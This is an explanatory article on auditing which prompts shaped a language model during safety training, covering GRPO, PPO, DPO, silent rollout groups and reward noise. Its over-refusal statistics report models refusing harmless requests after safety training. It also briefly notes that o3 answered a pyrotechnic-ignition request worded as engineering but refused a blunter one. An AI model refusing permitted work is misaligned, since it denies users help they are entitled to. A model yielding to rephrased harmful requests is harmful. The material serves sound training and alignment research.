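# Auditing which prompts shaped a model during safety training

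## How does safety training turn a prompt into a change in the model?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities that depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set the parameters by training the model to predict text, much of it from the web. After this, the model can continue a document but does not respond to requests consistently. Post-training teaches it how to respond, and safety training is the part of post-training that concerns harm. The developer gives the model requests, corrects or scores its answers, and adjusts the parameters so that the model declines to plan a burglary but still explains how a lock works.

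Each such request is a prompt, and developers collect thousands of them. They usually label each prompt with a risk category, a class of harm in their safety policy such as self-harm or privacy. Some of these prompts change the model a lot, but many barely change it, and nobody can tell which from the collection alone. To find out which prompts shaped the model, an auditor has to start with the ways a prompt can change the model's parameters.

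### Two requests and the usual stages

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) presents an open recipe for safety training. One of its harmful prompts is "How can I learn to steal people's wallets?" Suppose the training prompts also include a similarly worded but harmless request from a traveller who asks how thieves steal wallets on trains and how to stop them.

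The standard sequence of stages goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that recipe used about 10,000 worked examples, then 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Current recipes add parts but keep most of this structure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, details a recent recipe, the one used for Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download.

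In supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, the developer pairs a prompt with a finished answer, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer. The usual implementation leaves the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, so the model is trained to produce only the answer. That answer is a refusal for the theft request and real advice for the traveller. Kim and colleagues collected 1,000 harmful prompts, took four answers to each from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and ended up with about 3,600 examples. They deliberately kept this stage light so that the model's answers would stay varied enough for the later stages.

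Reflection builds its supervised examples more elaborately. One model receives the company's safety policy together with the request and writes several candidate answers, each with its reasoning. A language model acting as a judge discards candidates that help with a harmful request or refuse a benign one. Another model then rewrites the remaining candidates so that they no longer recite the policy, and the final training example omits the policy. For the model that undergoes Beam's safety training, safety examples make up 1.6% of the supervised examples and only 0.18% of the tokens.

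Safety training also uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person or another model preferred. A pair for the theft request might contain a refusal and a list of tips. The developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the scores to predict the labeled preferences, where the predicted probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), and r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores.

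Many safety recipes now replace or supplement the reward model with a judge that follows a written rule. Beam's judge classifies each response as an answer, a refusal or a pivot to something safer. For harmful requests, refusals and pivots pass and answers fail, and the reverse is true for harmless requests. When the prompt is a jailbreak, which disguises a harmful request to get past the model's training, the judge also receives the undisguised request.

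### Reinforcement learning, term by term

In the earlier stages of safety training, the model is given answers to imitate or compare. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

| Term | Meaning | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The model, viewed as a set of probabilities for every answer y to a prompt x | π(y ∣ x) |
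| Rollout | One answer that the model generates to a prompt during this stage | yᵢ ~ π(· ∣ x) |
| Grader | The reward model, classifier or rule that scores a rollout | R |
| Reward | The score that a rollout receives | rᵢ = R(x, yᵢ) |
| Baseline | The score to expect on this prompt | b(x) |
| Advantage | How far the reward lies above or below the baseline | Aᵢ = rᵢ − b(x) |
| Gradient | The direction that makes the rollout more likely, weighted by its advantage; the parameters θ take a small step along it | Δθ ∝ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ ∣ x) |
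| KL penalty | A charge for drifting away from a fixed earlier copy of the model, π₀ | β · KL(π ‖ π₀) |

A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, based on a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, counteracts large departures from the model as it was at the start of the stage, regardless of the grader's score.

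Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt and compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Take G = 8, the number Kim and colleagues used, and a grader that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Say that six of the eight answers to the theft request refuse and two give tips. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each refusal has an advantage of +0.58 and each set of tips −1.73. On the traveller's request, say, five rollouts help and three refuse. There each helpful answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each refusal −1.29. The same apologetic sentence gains probability after one prompt and loses it after the other, possibly within a single training step. (Had all eight rollouts on the theft request refused, every advantage would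 have been zero.)

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a rare lapse count for more per rollout than a common one. If only one of the eight rollouts had given tips, its advantage would have been −2.65. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Some variants drop the division for that reason, but they then learn less from hard prompts where a single rollout succeeds.

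Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds, uses a learned baseline, in which a second network, usually another copy of the model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage can then vary from token to token, whereas GRPO normally assigns one advantage to the whole answer. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO for safety training. PPO is harder to audit because eight identical rewards can still yield non-zero advantages if the second network predicted something else, and its predictions depend on all the other prompts it has been trained on.

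PPO and GRPO both usually take several small steps on the same batch of rollouts, and they clip the objective to keep each token's probability close to its value when the batch was sampled. Once a token's probability has moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favours, the token contributes no further gradient. The advantage recorded for a rollout therefore doesn't fully show how the rollout changed the parameters.

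Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without rollouts and graders in its basic form. It takes the preference pairs that would have trained a reward model and adjusts the model on them directly, by minimising

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ ∣ x)/π₀(y⁺ ∣ x) − log π(y⁻ ∣ x)/π₀(y⁻ ∣ x) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the preferred answer should gain more probability than the rejected one, relative to the earlier copy of the model. Somebody has already chosen two answers that differ, so a pair starts out with a gradient, which fades as the model comes to separate the two.

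### Why the harmless request is there, and what a category does

Training only on the theft request and similar prompts could easily produce a model that refuses the traveller too. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, Kim and colleagues found that the reward soon levelled off, answers became short, and the model refused even harmless and ambiguous requests. To counter this, they mixed in ordinary instructions and harmless prompts that look toxic, and scored these for helpfulness instead of safety.

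*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines safety and usefulness in one objective, which is to maximise the average of S(y) over harmful prompts plus λ times the average of U(y) over benign ones. S is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, U measures usefulness, and λ sets how much usefulness counts relative to safety. In the paper's experiments, training an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with plain GRPO cut harmful answers on the HarmBench test from 52% to 19%, but raised refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 0.4% to 25.6%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the XSTest refusal rate did not change, so the size of this side effect depends a good deal on the model.

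Recipes build the two aims into the reward in different ways. Zhang and colleagues add a fixed amount for a refusal when the prompt is labelled "harmful" and subtract the same amount when it is labelled "benign". *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives more reward on harmful prompts when the model recognises the danger earlier in its reasoning, and uses a different, refusal-based reward model for benign prompts. Reflection includes one harmless task for every five harmful ones in Beam's safety tasks, which together make up a fixed 5% of the reinforcement learning mixture. In each design, the prompt's label determines which behaviour is rewarded. If someone mislabels the traveller's request as harmful, training pushes the model towards refusing travellers.

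The risk category can matter just as directly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which every safety prompt has a category, such as "Illicit Wrongdoing", "Erotic" or "Privacy". Each category has its own specification of what an unsafe answer is. The specification guides both the supervised examples and the reinforcement learning, so the category helps determine what the model learns. Kim and colleagues instead use a moderation classifier to score each answer for several topics, such as hate and violence, and the worst score sets the reward, whichever category the prompt came from. A count of prompts by category therefore means something different under each system.

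Yuan and colleagues also show how hard it is to separate the two kinds of request. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. They attribute this to training that focuses on the prompt's apparent intent. Their replacement reward multiplies two scores for the answer itself, r = h · s, with helpfulness h and safety s each between 0 and 1. The reward is therefore zero for an unsafe answer and low for a bare refusal, which is safe but gives little help.

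### More than one way in

The theft request could appear at one or more of these stages. Lambert points out that the InstructGPT paper does not document whether prompts recurred across stages, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how often they did. Kim and colleagues kept the supervised prompts separate from the reinforcement learning prompts. If the two sets overlap, a log of rollouts captures only part of a prompt's effect on the model.

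A prompt's least visible influence is through the reward model. Suppose an annotator compares two answers to the theft request and marks the refusal as better. Training on that judgement changes the reward model, which then scores rollouts on thousands of other prompts. The theft request may therefore shift rewards throughout the reinforcement learning stage, even if it never appears there.

Prompts outside the safety data can also affect how readily the model refuses. Reflection trains Beam to be helpful on ordinary questions and requests for advice, using a judge that compares answers on nine attributes. One attribute is safety, which includes not refusing too much, and another grader penalises unwarranted refusals. An auditor who looked only at prompts with a risk category would miss this influence.

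Supervised examples determine which behaviours reinforcement learning can strengthen. If a model never refuses the theft request, the grader has no refusals to reward. Reflection had the same problem with a different behaviour, admitting ignorance. The starting model rarely did this, so the company added supervised examples of it before trying to reinforce it.

Training does not always end with reinforcement learning. Reflection trains one model for technical work and another for safety and conversation, then merges them by distillation. A third model generates answers and learns to match the token probabilities of whichever of the two suits the task. In Reflection's own tests, reinforcement learning raised the safety model's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. During distillation, refusals of harmful requests fell by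 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. Even a detailed record of the reinforcement learning stage would therefore have described a more cautious model than the one Reflection released.

### Exposure, signal and causal effect

It helps to distinguish whether training showed the model a prompt, whether the prompt produced an update, and whether that update caused something the model does now.

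The first question concerns exposure, which the dataset alone can't establish because developers filter prompts. Reflection, for example, drops safety tasks that the model already handles reliably after supervised fine-tuning, so a prompt can be in the dataset, labeled with a risk category, and never be used in reinforcement learning. An audit therefore has to have a record of how many times the model saw each prompt at each stage.

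Signal is the contribution a prompt makes to the update when the model sees it. In the worked example, the theft request's signal is towards refusing. A developer can calculate the signal from the rewards, the advantages and, with more effort, the gradients, all of which already exist during training.

A prompt's causal effect is the difference between the model that exists and the one that the same training would have produced without the prompt. A prompt with a strong training signal may still have little effect, because later training may undo the update, as distillation partly did for Beam, or because fifty similar prompts may have produced the same change anyway. A prompt with no signal of its own in reinforcement learning may still have had an effect through the reward model or the supervised examples.

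Effects also spread beyond the subject of the prompts. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes adding a small share of data on beneficial traits to an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture. Compared with models that had the same starting point and training compute, the resulting models behaved better both within and outside the added dataset. This is good evidence that the added data as a whole had an effect, but it doesn't show which prompts were responsible. Testing that directly would mean retraining the model once for each prompt, with that prompt left out, which takes too much compute when there are thousands of prompts.

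## When does a prompt teach the model nothing?

Retraining without a prompt takes a lot of compute, but you can tell from the rewards alone that a prompt contributed nothing to a particular GRPO update. A group is silent when every rollout in it earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. This happens, for example, when a pass-or-fail grader scores eight refusals of the theft request. A group with both safe and unsafe rollouts is mixed, and how strongly it affects the model depends heavily on how evenly the rollouts split between safe and unsafe.

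### How the split sets the size of the update

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for pass-or-fail rewards. Take G rollouts, of which k pass (reward 1) and the rest fail (reward 0). For each rollout let vᵢ = ∇ log π(yᵢ ∣ x), the direction that makes the answer more likely. Statisticians call this the score vector, which has nothing to do with the grader's score. Write v̄₊ for the average of these vectors over the passing rollouts and v̄₋ for the average over the failing ones. The GRPO update on the prompt is then

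g = s · (v̄₊ − v̄₋), where s = √(k(G − k)) / G

The number s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the same number that GRPO divides by. The proof is short:

1. The mean reward is k/G. For rewards of 0 and 1 the variance is the mean times one minus the mean, or k(G − k)/G², and its square root is s.
2. Each passing rollout therefore has the advantage (G − k)/(Gs), and each failing one −k/(Gs).
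3. GRPO multiplies each vector by its advantage and averages over the group. The k passing rollouts contribute k(G − k)/(G²s) · v̄₊, and the G − k failing ones contribute the same factor times −v̄₋.
4. Since k(G − k)/G² equals s², the common factor is s²/s = s.

When k is 0 or G, the advantage formula divides zero by zero. The update is zero whether an implementation adds a tiny constant to the denominator, as Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, or sets the advantages to zero, as Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) do in *ExTra*.

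For G = 8 and a harmful prompt, where safe answers pass, the values are:

| Safe rollouts (k) | Advantage of each safe one | Advantage of each unsafe one | s | s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
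| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A single lapse among eight answers has a very large advantage, but the group as a whole has a smaller multiplier than an evenly split group. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in a different way in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*. They show that the positive advantages in a group of G answers add up to at most G/2, and that with pass-or-fail rewards only an even split reaches that maximum.

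The length of the update depends on v̄₊ − v̄₋ as well as on s. Bay and Yearick describe s as the length itself, which is exact in their one-parameter example because v̄₊ − v̄₋ equals 1 there. In a language model, that difference depends on how unlike the two sets of answers are. Four refusals and four lists of tips pull the parameters in different directions. If the grader passed four answers and failed four nearly identical ones, the directions would mostly cancel and the update would be small even though s is 0.5. A value of s near zero is therefore good evidence that the prompt changed the model little at that step, but a high value shows only that it could have changed the model a lot.

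The formula also leaves out the KL penalty and covers only the first step on a fresh batch of rollouts, before clipping has any effect. It needs pass-or-fail rewards, because a graded reward will rarely give eight safe answers exactly the same score.

### The chance of a silent group

Suppose the model answers a prompt safely with probability p and the rollouts are independent. All G of them are safe with probability p^G, and all are unsafe with probability (1 − p)^G, so

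P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

Chen and colleagues prove the equivalent formula for mixed groups, 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, as a theorem about safety training. With G = 8:

| Chance of a safe answer (p) | One group is silent | Three groups are all silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | practically never |
| 0.9 | 43% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 29% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 79% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model answers unsafely 99% of the time teaches it nothing as often as one that it answers safely 99% of the time.

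The last row matters most for an audit. A model that gives unsafe answers to 1% of harmful requests still has something to learn, and a developer might show it each prompt three times, with eight rollouts each time. The chance that all 24 rollouts are safe is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. (The chance that a group of eight is all unsafe is negligible here.) Out of 1,000 such prompts, about 786 would never produce a mixed group and about 214 would, even though the model is equally likely to answer each one unsafely. A record of which prompts produced signal therefore partly reflects chance. A prompt would need nine groups of eight to have a better than even chance of producing at least one mixed group. These figures assume that p stays constant, but in practice it changes during training.

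Applying the formula to a risk category's average safety rate gives a lower bound on the share of silent groups, because the curve p^G + (1 − p)^G bends upwards. The true share is higher whenever the prompts have different safety rates. For example, if every prompt in a category has p = 0.9, 43% of its groups are silent. If nine prompts in ten are always safe and the tenth never is, the average is still 0.9, but every group is silent.

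Bay and Yearick checked the formula on Big-Math, a public collection of 215,608 math problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. The formula gives a 44% share of silent groups at G = 8, and drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. Larger groups reduce the share slowly, to 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64.

They also count 11.2% of the problems as silent at every group size, because the model solved them either every time or never. Some of these problems would turn out mixed with enough sampling, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Likewise, a safety prompt with a perfect record over 64 answers could still produce a failure if sampled more.

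The Big-Math data come from a model that was not being trained. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports logs from a GRPO training run with groups of eight on MATH, another mathematics dataset. In that run, 59% of 16,882 training steps had no variation in reward. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late, as expected when a model masters more of its problems. Bay and Yearick saw the same rise in a simulation with 6,000 toy prompts, and the formula matched it almost perfectly. This is weak confirmation because each toy prompt had its own parameter and met the formula's assumptions by construction.

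All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where difficulty varies widely from problem to problem. The formula also applies to safety prompts, but the 44% figure doesn't, because it depends on how p is distributed across the collection. Chen and colleagues found, however, that silent groups are common in safety training too.

### A more general result about the average update

A silent group might look like a mere accident of sampling, to be cured with more rollouts. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved something that rules this out as a complete cure. Their theorem concerns the expected gradient, which averages over every answer the model could give to a prompt, weighted by its probability. For rewards between −1 and 1,

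‖∇V(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ(x; θ) · STD[r(x, y)]^(2/3)

Here V is the average reward on prompt x, L is the length of the output in tokens, and γ measures how strongly a change in the parameters can move the model's raw token scores. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. The bound shrinks to zero as STD does. The right-hand side does not include the average reward, so the gradient vanishes whether the model reliably succeeds or reliably fails.

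Raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of others. If all the likely answers earn the same reward, shifting probability among them doesn't change the average reward. A better answer may exist, but the softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, makes the push towards an answer proportional to the probability it already has, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance gets almost no push. More rollouts would estimate this tiny gradient more accurately but wouldn't make it larger.

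To separate the effect from poor sampling, Razin and colleagues trained small classifiers with so few possible labels that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. On examples where the model started with almost no probability on the right label, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward in a reasonable time, but supervised training did so quickly. For a simplified linear model, they prove that reinforcement learning needs time at least on the order of 1/STD², while supervised training needs only on the order of ln(1/STD). Ignoring constant factors, a standard deviation (STD) of 0.01 gives 10,000 for reinforcement learning and about 5 for supervised training.

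The theorem extends to PPO with one extra term:

‖∇V_PPO(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ(x; θ) · (STD[r(x, y)]^(2/3) + (2/δ) · TV)

where δ is the clipping range and TV is the total variation distance between the current policy and the one that produced the rollouts. That distance is zero at the start of each PPO iteration and usually stays small, so PPO gives these prompts little more signal.

The optimizer does not help either. Adam, the usual choice, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, but only after the contributions of all the prompts in the batch have been added together. If one prompt contributes 1 and another 0.001, the second is still a thousand times weaker after rescaling. Razin and colleagues used Adam and still saw the problem. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10. Increasing the learning rate,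 the sampling temperature or an entropy bonus did not improve this, but supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised it to 0.54.

Those experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, and none of the rewards were learned from human feedback. The theorem doesn't depend on the model's size. It is relevant to safety because, as Razin and colleagues note, vanishing gradients are likely when training is meant to reverse something the model already does.

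### Dividing by s, leaving it out, or discarding zeros

GRPO has two well-known variants that differ from it in how they treat s. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that keeps the division and discards silent groups. Bay and Yearick put all three in the same terms, where Δ stands for v̄₊ − v̄₋:

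| Method | What it does with s | Mixed group | Silent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by it | s · Δ | Stays in the batch with a zero update |
| Dr. GRPO | Leaves out the division | s² · Δ | Stays in the batch with a zero update |
| DAPO | Divides by it and filters on it | s · Δ | Replaced by another prompt's group |

Liu and colleagues drop the division to remove the bias that Lambert describes, towards prompts with nearly uniform results. GRPO favours these prompts only relative to Dr. GRPO, since both methods give them less weight than evenly split prompts. A group of eight with one lapse has 66% of the multiplier of an evenly split group under GRPO, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO.

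With very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p over the prompts, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 · arcsin √p. Under GRPO's objective, going from 98% to 99% safe counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%. This may be an unwanted bias in mathematics, but it is easier to defend in safety training because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of unsafe answers. The effect is modest with ordinary group sizes. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, prompts with p below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

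Dividing by s does not make the advantages accurate, either. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that looking only at mixed groups distorts the estimates in a way that depends on difficulty, and that the division rescales the distortion without removing it. When the prompt with p = 0.99 produces a mixed group of eight, the group almost always has seven safe answers and one unsafe one, as if p were 0.875. Using the true p, each safe answer should have an advantage of about +0.10 and the unsafe one about −9.9, but GRPO assigns +0.38 and −2.65. An auditor who used these advantages to measure surprise would overestimate how surprising the safe answers were and underestimate how surprising the unsafe one was.

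Under DAPO's rule, called dynamic sampling, the system draws prompts and samples 16 rollouts for each. It drops every prompt whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing until 512 prompts remain. DAPO argues that these dropped prompts would shrink the batch's gradient and make it noisier, and that they become more common as the model improves. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised the system's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

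Later results are less favourable. Kim, Yang and colleagues counted every rollout, including discarded ones, across eight combinations of model and group size. DAPO needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many rollouts as their own method to reach the same accuracy, and in two cases never reached it. Plain GRPO also reached that accuracy with fewer rollouts than DAPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after about step 75. It partly attributes this to the filter, which it says can remove all the correct responses to a prompt, but that is hard to reconcile with a rule that drops whole groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects more convincingly that, with a fixed group size, the filter mostly removes very hard and very easy prompts and so narrows training to those of medium difficulty.

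Dynamic sampling causes two problems for an auditor. A log that starts after the filter omits the silent groups, so the auditor can't distinguish a prompt that the system tried and discarded 20 times from one it never tried. The filter also changes the mix of categories. Suppose a developer draws equally from privacy and self-harm prompts, and 10% of the privacy groups but 90% of the self-harm groups are silent. Privacy prompts will then make up 90% of the final batch.

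### What still acts on a silent group

A silent group has no reward-driven update, but other terms in the training objective may still produce one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, works out the weight on the gradient of each token in a rollout:

Aᵢ + β · (π₀(token) / π(token) − 1)

where π₀ is the earlier copy of the model used in the KL penalty. When the advantage is zero, the second part remains. It is negative for tokens that the model now favours more than the earlier copy did, and positive for those it favours less, so it draws the model back to where it started. Say training has raised the probability that an answer to the theft request begins with "Sorry" from 0.5 to 0.9. With the value of β in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.04, the weight on that word is about −0.02. That is small next to the advantages in a mixed group, but a silent group late in training does very slightly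 undo what earlier groups achieved.

Some recipes, such as DAPO, omit the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that a learned reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, which is a reason to keep the policy from drifting. Rule-based rewards don't have this limit, so many systems that use them can drop the penalty. Safety training often uses learned graders, so the reason to keep it applies there. Some PPO recipes subtract the penalty from the reward, so eight answers with the same safety verdict end up with different total rewards. A log for such a recipe has to store the grader's verdict separately from the total reward.

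Some recipes also include an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more answers. With this bonus, a prompt with no safety signal can still change how the model behaves, though not by making it safer. Chen and colleagues worked out the effect when every answer within reach is unsafe and earns the same reward. Only the KL and entropy terms then act, and the best policy is proportional to π₀^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H) and the two λs are the weights of the terms. Since α is below 1, this policy is flatter than the starting policy, π₀. If the weights are equal and the model starts with two unsafe answers at 80% and 20%, it ends up at 67% and 33%. Chen and colleagues also saw this pattern in training, where the rate of unsafe answers on hard prompts stayed high while their variety grew.

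Training on other prompts can also change the model's answers to a silent prompt, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update from a mixed group on burglary may make the model more likely to refuse the theft request, or less likely if the burglary prompt was mislabelled as harmless. So a prompt can be silent at one step and mixed at a later one without contributing to any update in between.

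### Other training methods

A zero advantage comes from comparing rollouts within a group, and other methods lose their signal under different conditions. *DeepSeekMath* compares these methods by the weight each places on a token's gradient. One of them, rejection sampling fine-tuning, samples several answers from the model, keeps those that pass, and trains the model on them as if they were supervised examples.

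| Method | Weight on a token's gradient | When a prompt's signal fades |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Always 1 | When the model already gives the supplied answer almost all the probability |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 1 if the answer passes, 0 if it fails | When no answer passes, or the passing ones are already near-certain |
| DPO | One half at first (times β), then less | When the model has separated the two answers |
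| PPO | Reward compared with a learned prediction | When the prediction matches the reward |
| GRPO | Group-relative advantage, plus any KL term | When all rewards in the group are equal |

Supervised training can teach a model to refuse a request it has never refused before, because someone else supplies the refusal. When a model gives eight answers to a prompt, rejection sampling trains on all of them if they are all safe, but has nothing to train on if they are all unsafe.

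If a developer builds DPO preference pairs by sampling answers from the model, and every answer to a prompt is safe, the developer has no unsafe answer to pair with a safe one. The prompt then either drops out of the dataset before training begins or stays in with a pair that differs in something else, such as tone. An auditor of a DPO run would need the list of prompts that yielded no pair, the counterpart of GRPO's silent groups.

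PPO can still update the model when every rollout earns the same reward. If the second network predicts 0.9 and all eight rollouts earn 1, PPO makes all eight slightly more likely. This is consistent with the theorem of Razin and colleagues, which concerns the expected gradient and a version of PPO that uses the true average reward as its baseline. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) goes through the standard proof that a baseline has no effect on the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the token being chosen. An error in the baseline therefore cancels out over many rollouts, but not over eight. When every rollout on a prompt earns the same reward, PPO's update for that prompt is mostly noise from the second network's errors.

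## Can a prompt produce updates that have little to do with safety?

With a pass-or-fail grader, eight refusals of the theft request produce no reward-driven update. But a reward model rarely gives eight refusals exactly the same score, and under GRPO even a tiny difference produces full-sized advantages.

Suppose the reward model scores four of the refusals at 0.97 and four at 0.98. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation 0.005, so the advantages are

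(0.98 − 0.975) / 0.005 = +1 and (0.97 − 0.975) / 0.005 = −1

With a pass-or-fail grader, a group of four refusals and four sets of tips gets the same advantages as the earlier group, although the gap between its rewards is 100 times as large. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change GRPO's advantages. The squared advantages add up to 8 in any group of eight whose rewards aren't all equal. An auditor who has only the advantages can't tell these two groups apart. The tiny constant that some implementations add to the denominator doesn't help, since a typical value such as 0.000001 is far smaller than the earlier group's standard deviation of 0.005.

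The same thing can happen when every answer is harmful. If four of eight sets of tips score 0.02 and the other four score 0.03, the four that score 0.03 get an advantage of +1, and training makes those harmful answers more likely.

As in any mixed group, the update mostly cancels out if the answers are nearly identical. But if the four better-scoring refusals happen to be the longer ones, the model learns to write longer refusals.

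### Noise and the division by the standard deviation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse this by splitting each reward into the answer's true quality and an error:

rᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ

If the error has variance τ², the variance of the rewards is about Var(f) + τ². GRPO divides by the square root of this sum, so each prompt contributes the same total variance to the update, whether it comes from quality or error. The share that comes from error is τ² / (Var(f) + τ²). For an error with a standard deviation of 0.005, the two groups above compare as follows:

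| Group of eight | Var(f) | Share due to error | Typical advantage with division | Typical advantage without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four refusals, four sets of tips | 0.25 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eight equally good refusals | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.005 |

A reward model usually gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring it again won't reveal an error. The errors may also follow a pattern, such as a small preference for apologies. For both reasons, "noise" is a slightly misleading word for them. Random errors partly cancel over many updates, while consistent ones add up. After 100 equally large updates in random directions, a model is typically about 10 update-lengths from where it started, compared with 100 if the updates all go in the same direction.

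To test the effect of the division, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight rollouts per prompt and a learned reward model. Dropping the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. When training also rewarded varied answers, the AlpacaEval score rose by 3.5 points but the creative writing score fell by 0.9. On mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards, the division made little difference. These results fit the noise explanation but don't show that noise was the cause, because dropping the division gives less weight to every prompt with closely spaced rewards, including those where the small differences are real.

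Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into a more extreme case in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*. They trained a model to rewrite search queries and documents so that a search engine would match them better, and estimated each reward from random combinations of rewrites. The variance of these estimates was only about 0.00001. When all the rewrites in a group were equally good, GRPO's division still scaled the leftover variation up to full size, and training failed. They fixed this by subtracting the mean without dividing, but this worked well only after they also rebalanced the weight of queries and documents.

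Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied the same problem in language models trained to act over several turns, in tasks such as puzzles and navigation. They prove that the expected gradient on a prompt x, before any division, satisfies

‖g(x)‖ ≤ √RV(x) · √E‖v‖²

where RV is the variance of the rewards across the model's answers to that prompt, and v is the direction that makes an answer more likely. Like the bound from Razin and colleagues, it shrinks to zero as the rewards converge. GRPO divides by √RV, however, which cancels that factor, so the bound no longer guarantees that a prompt with nearly equal rewards has little effect.

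They also show that, with the division, the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is at least

(1/G) · (τ² / RV) · E‖v‖²

In the table above, the share due to error is the ratio τ²/RV. If E‖v‖² is the same for both groups, this minimum is 10,000 times higher for the eight equally good refusals than for the mixed group. Without the division, both groups would have the same minimum.

Another theorem caps the ratio of signal to noise at √G · √RV / τ. RV includes the noise, so this cap never falls below √G, even when all the variation is noise. The proof also works with Var(f) in place of RV, which gives a cap that falls to zero in that case.

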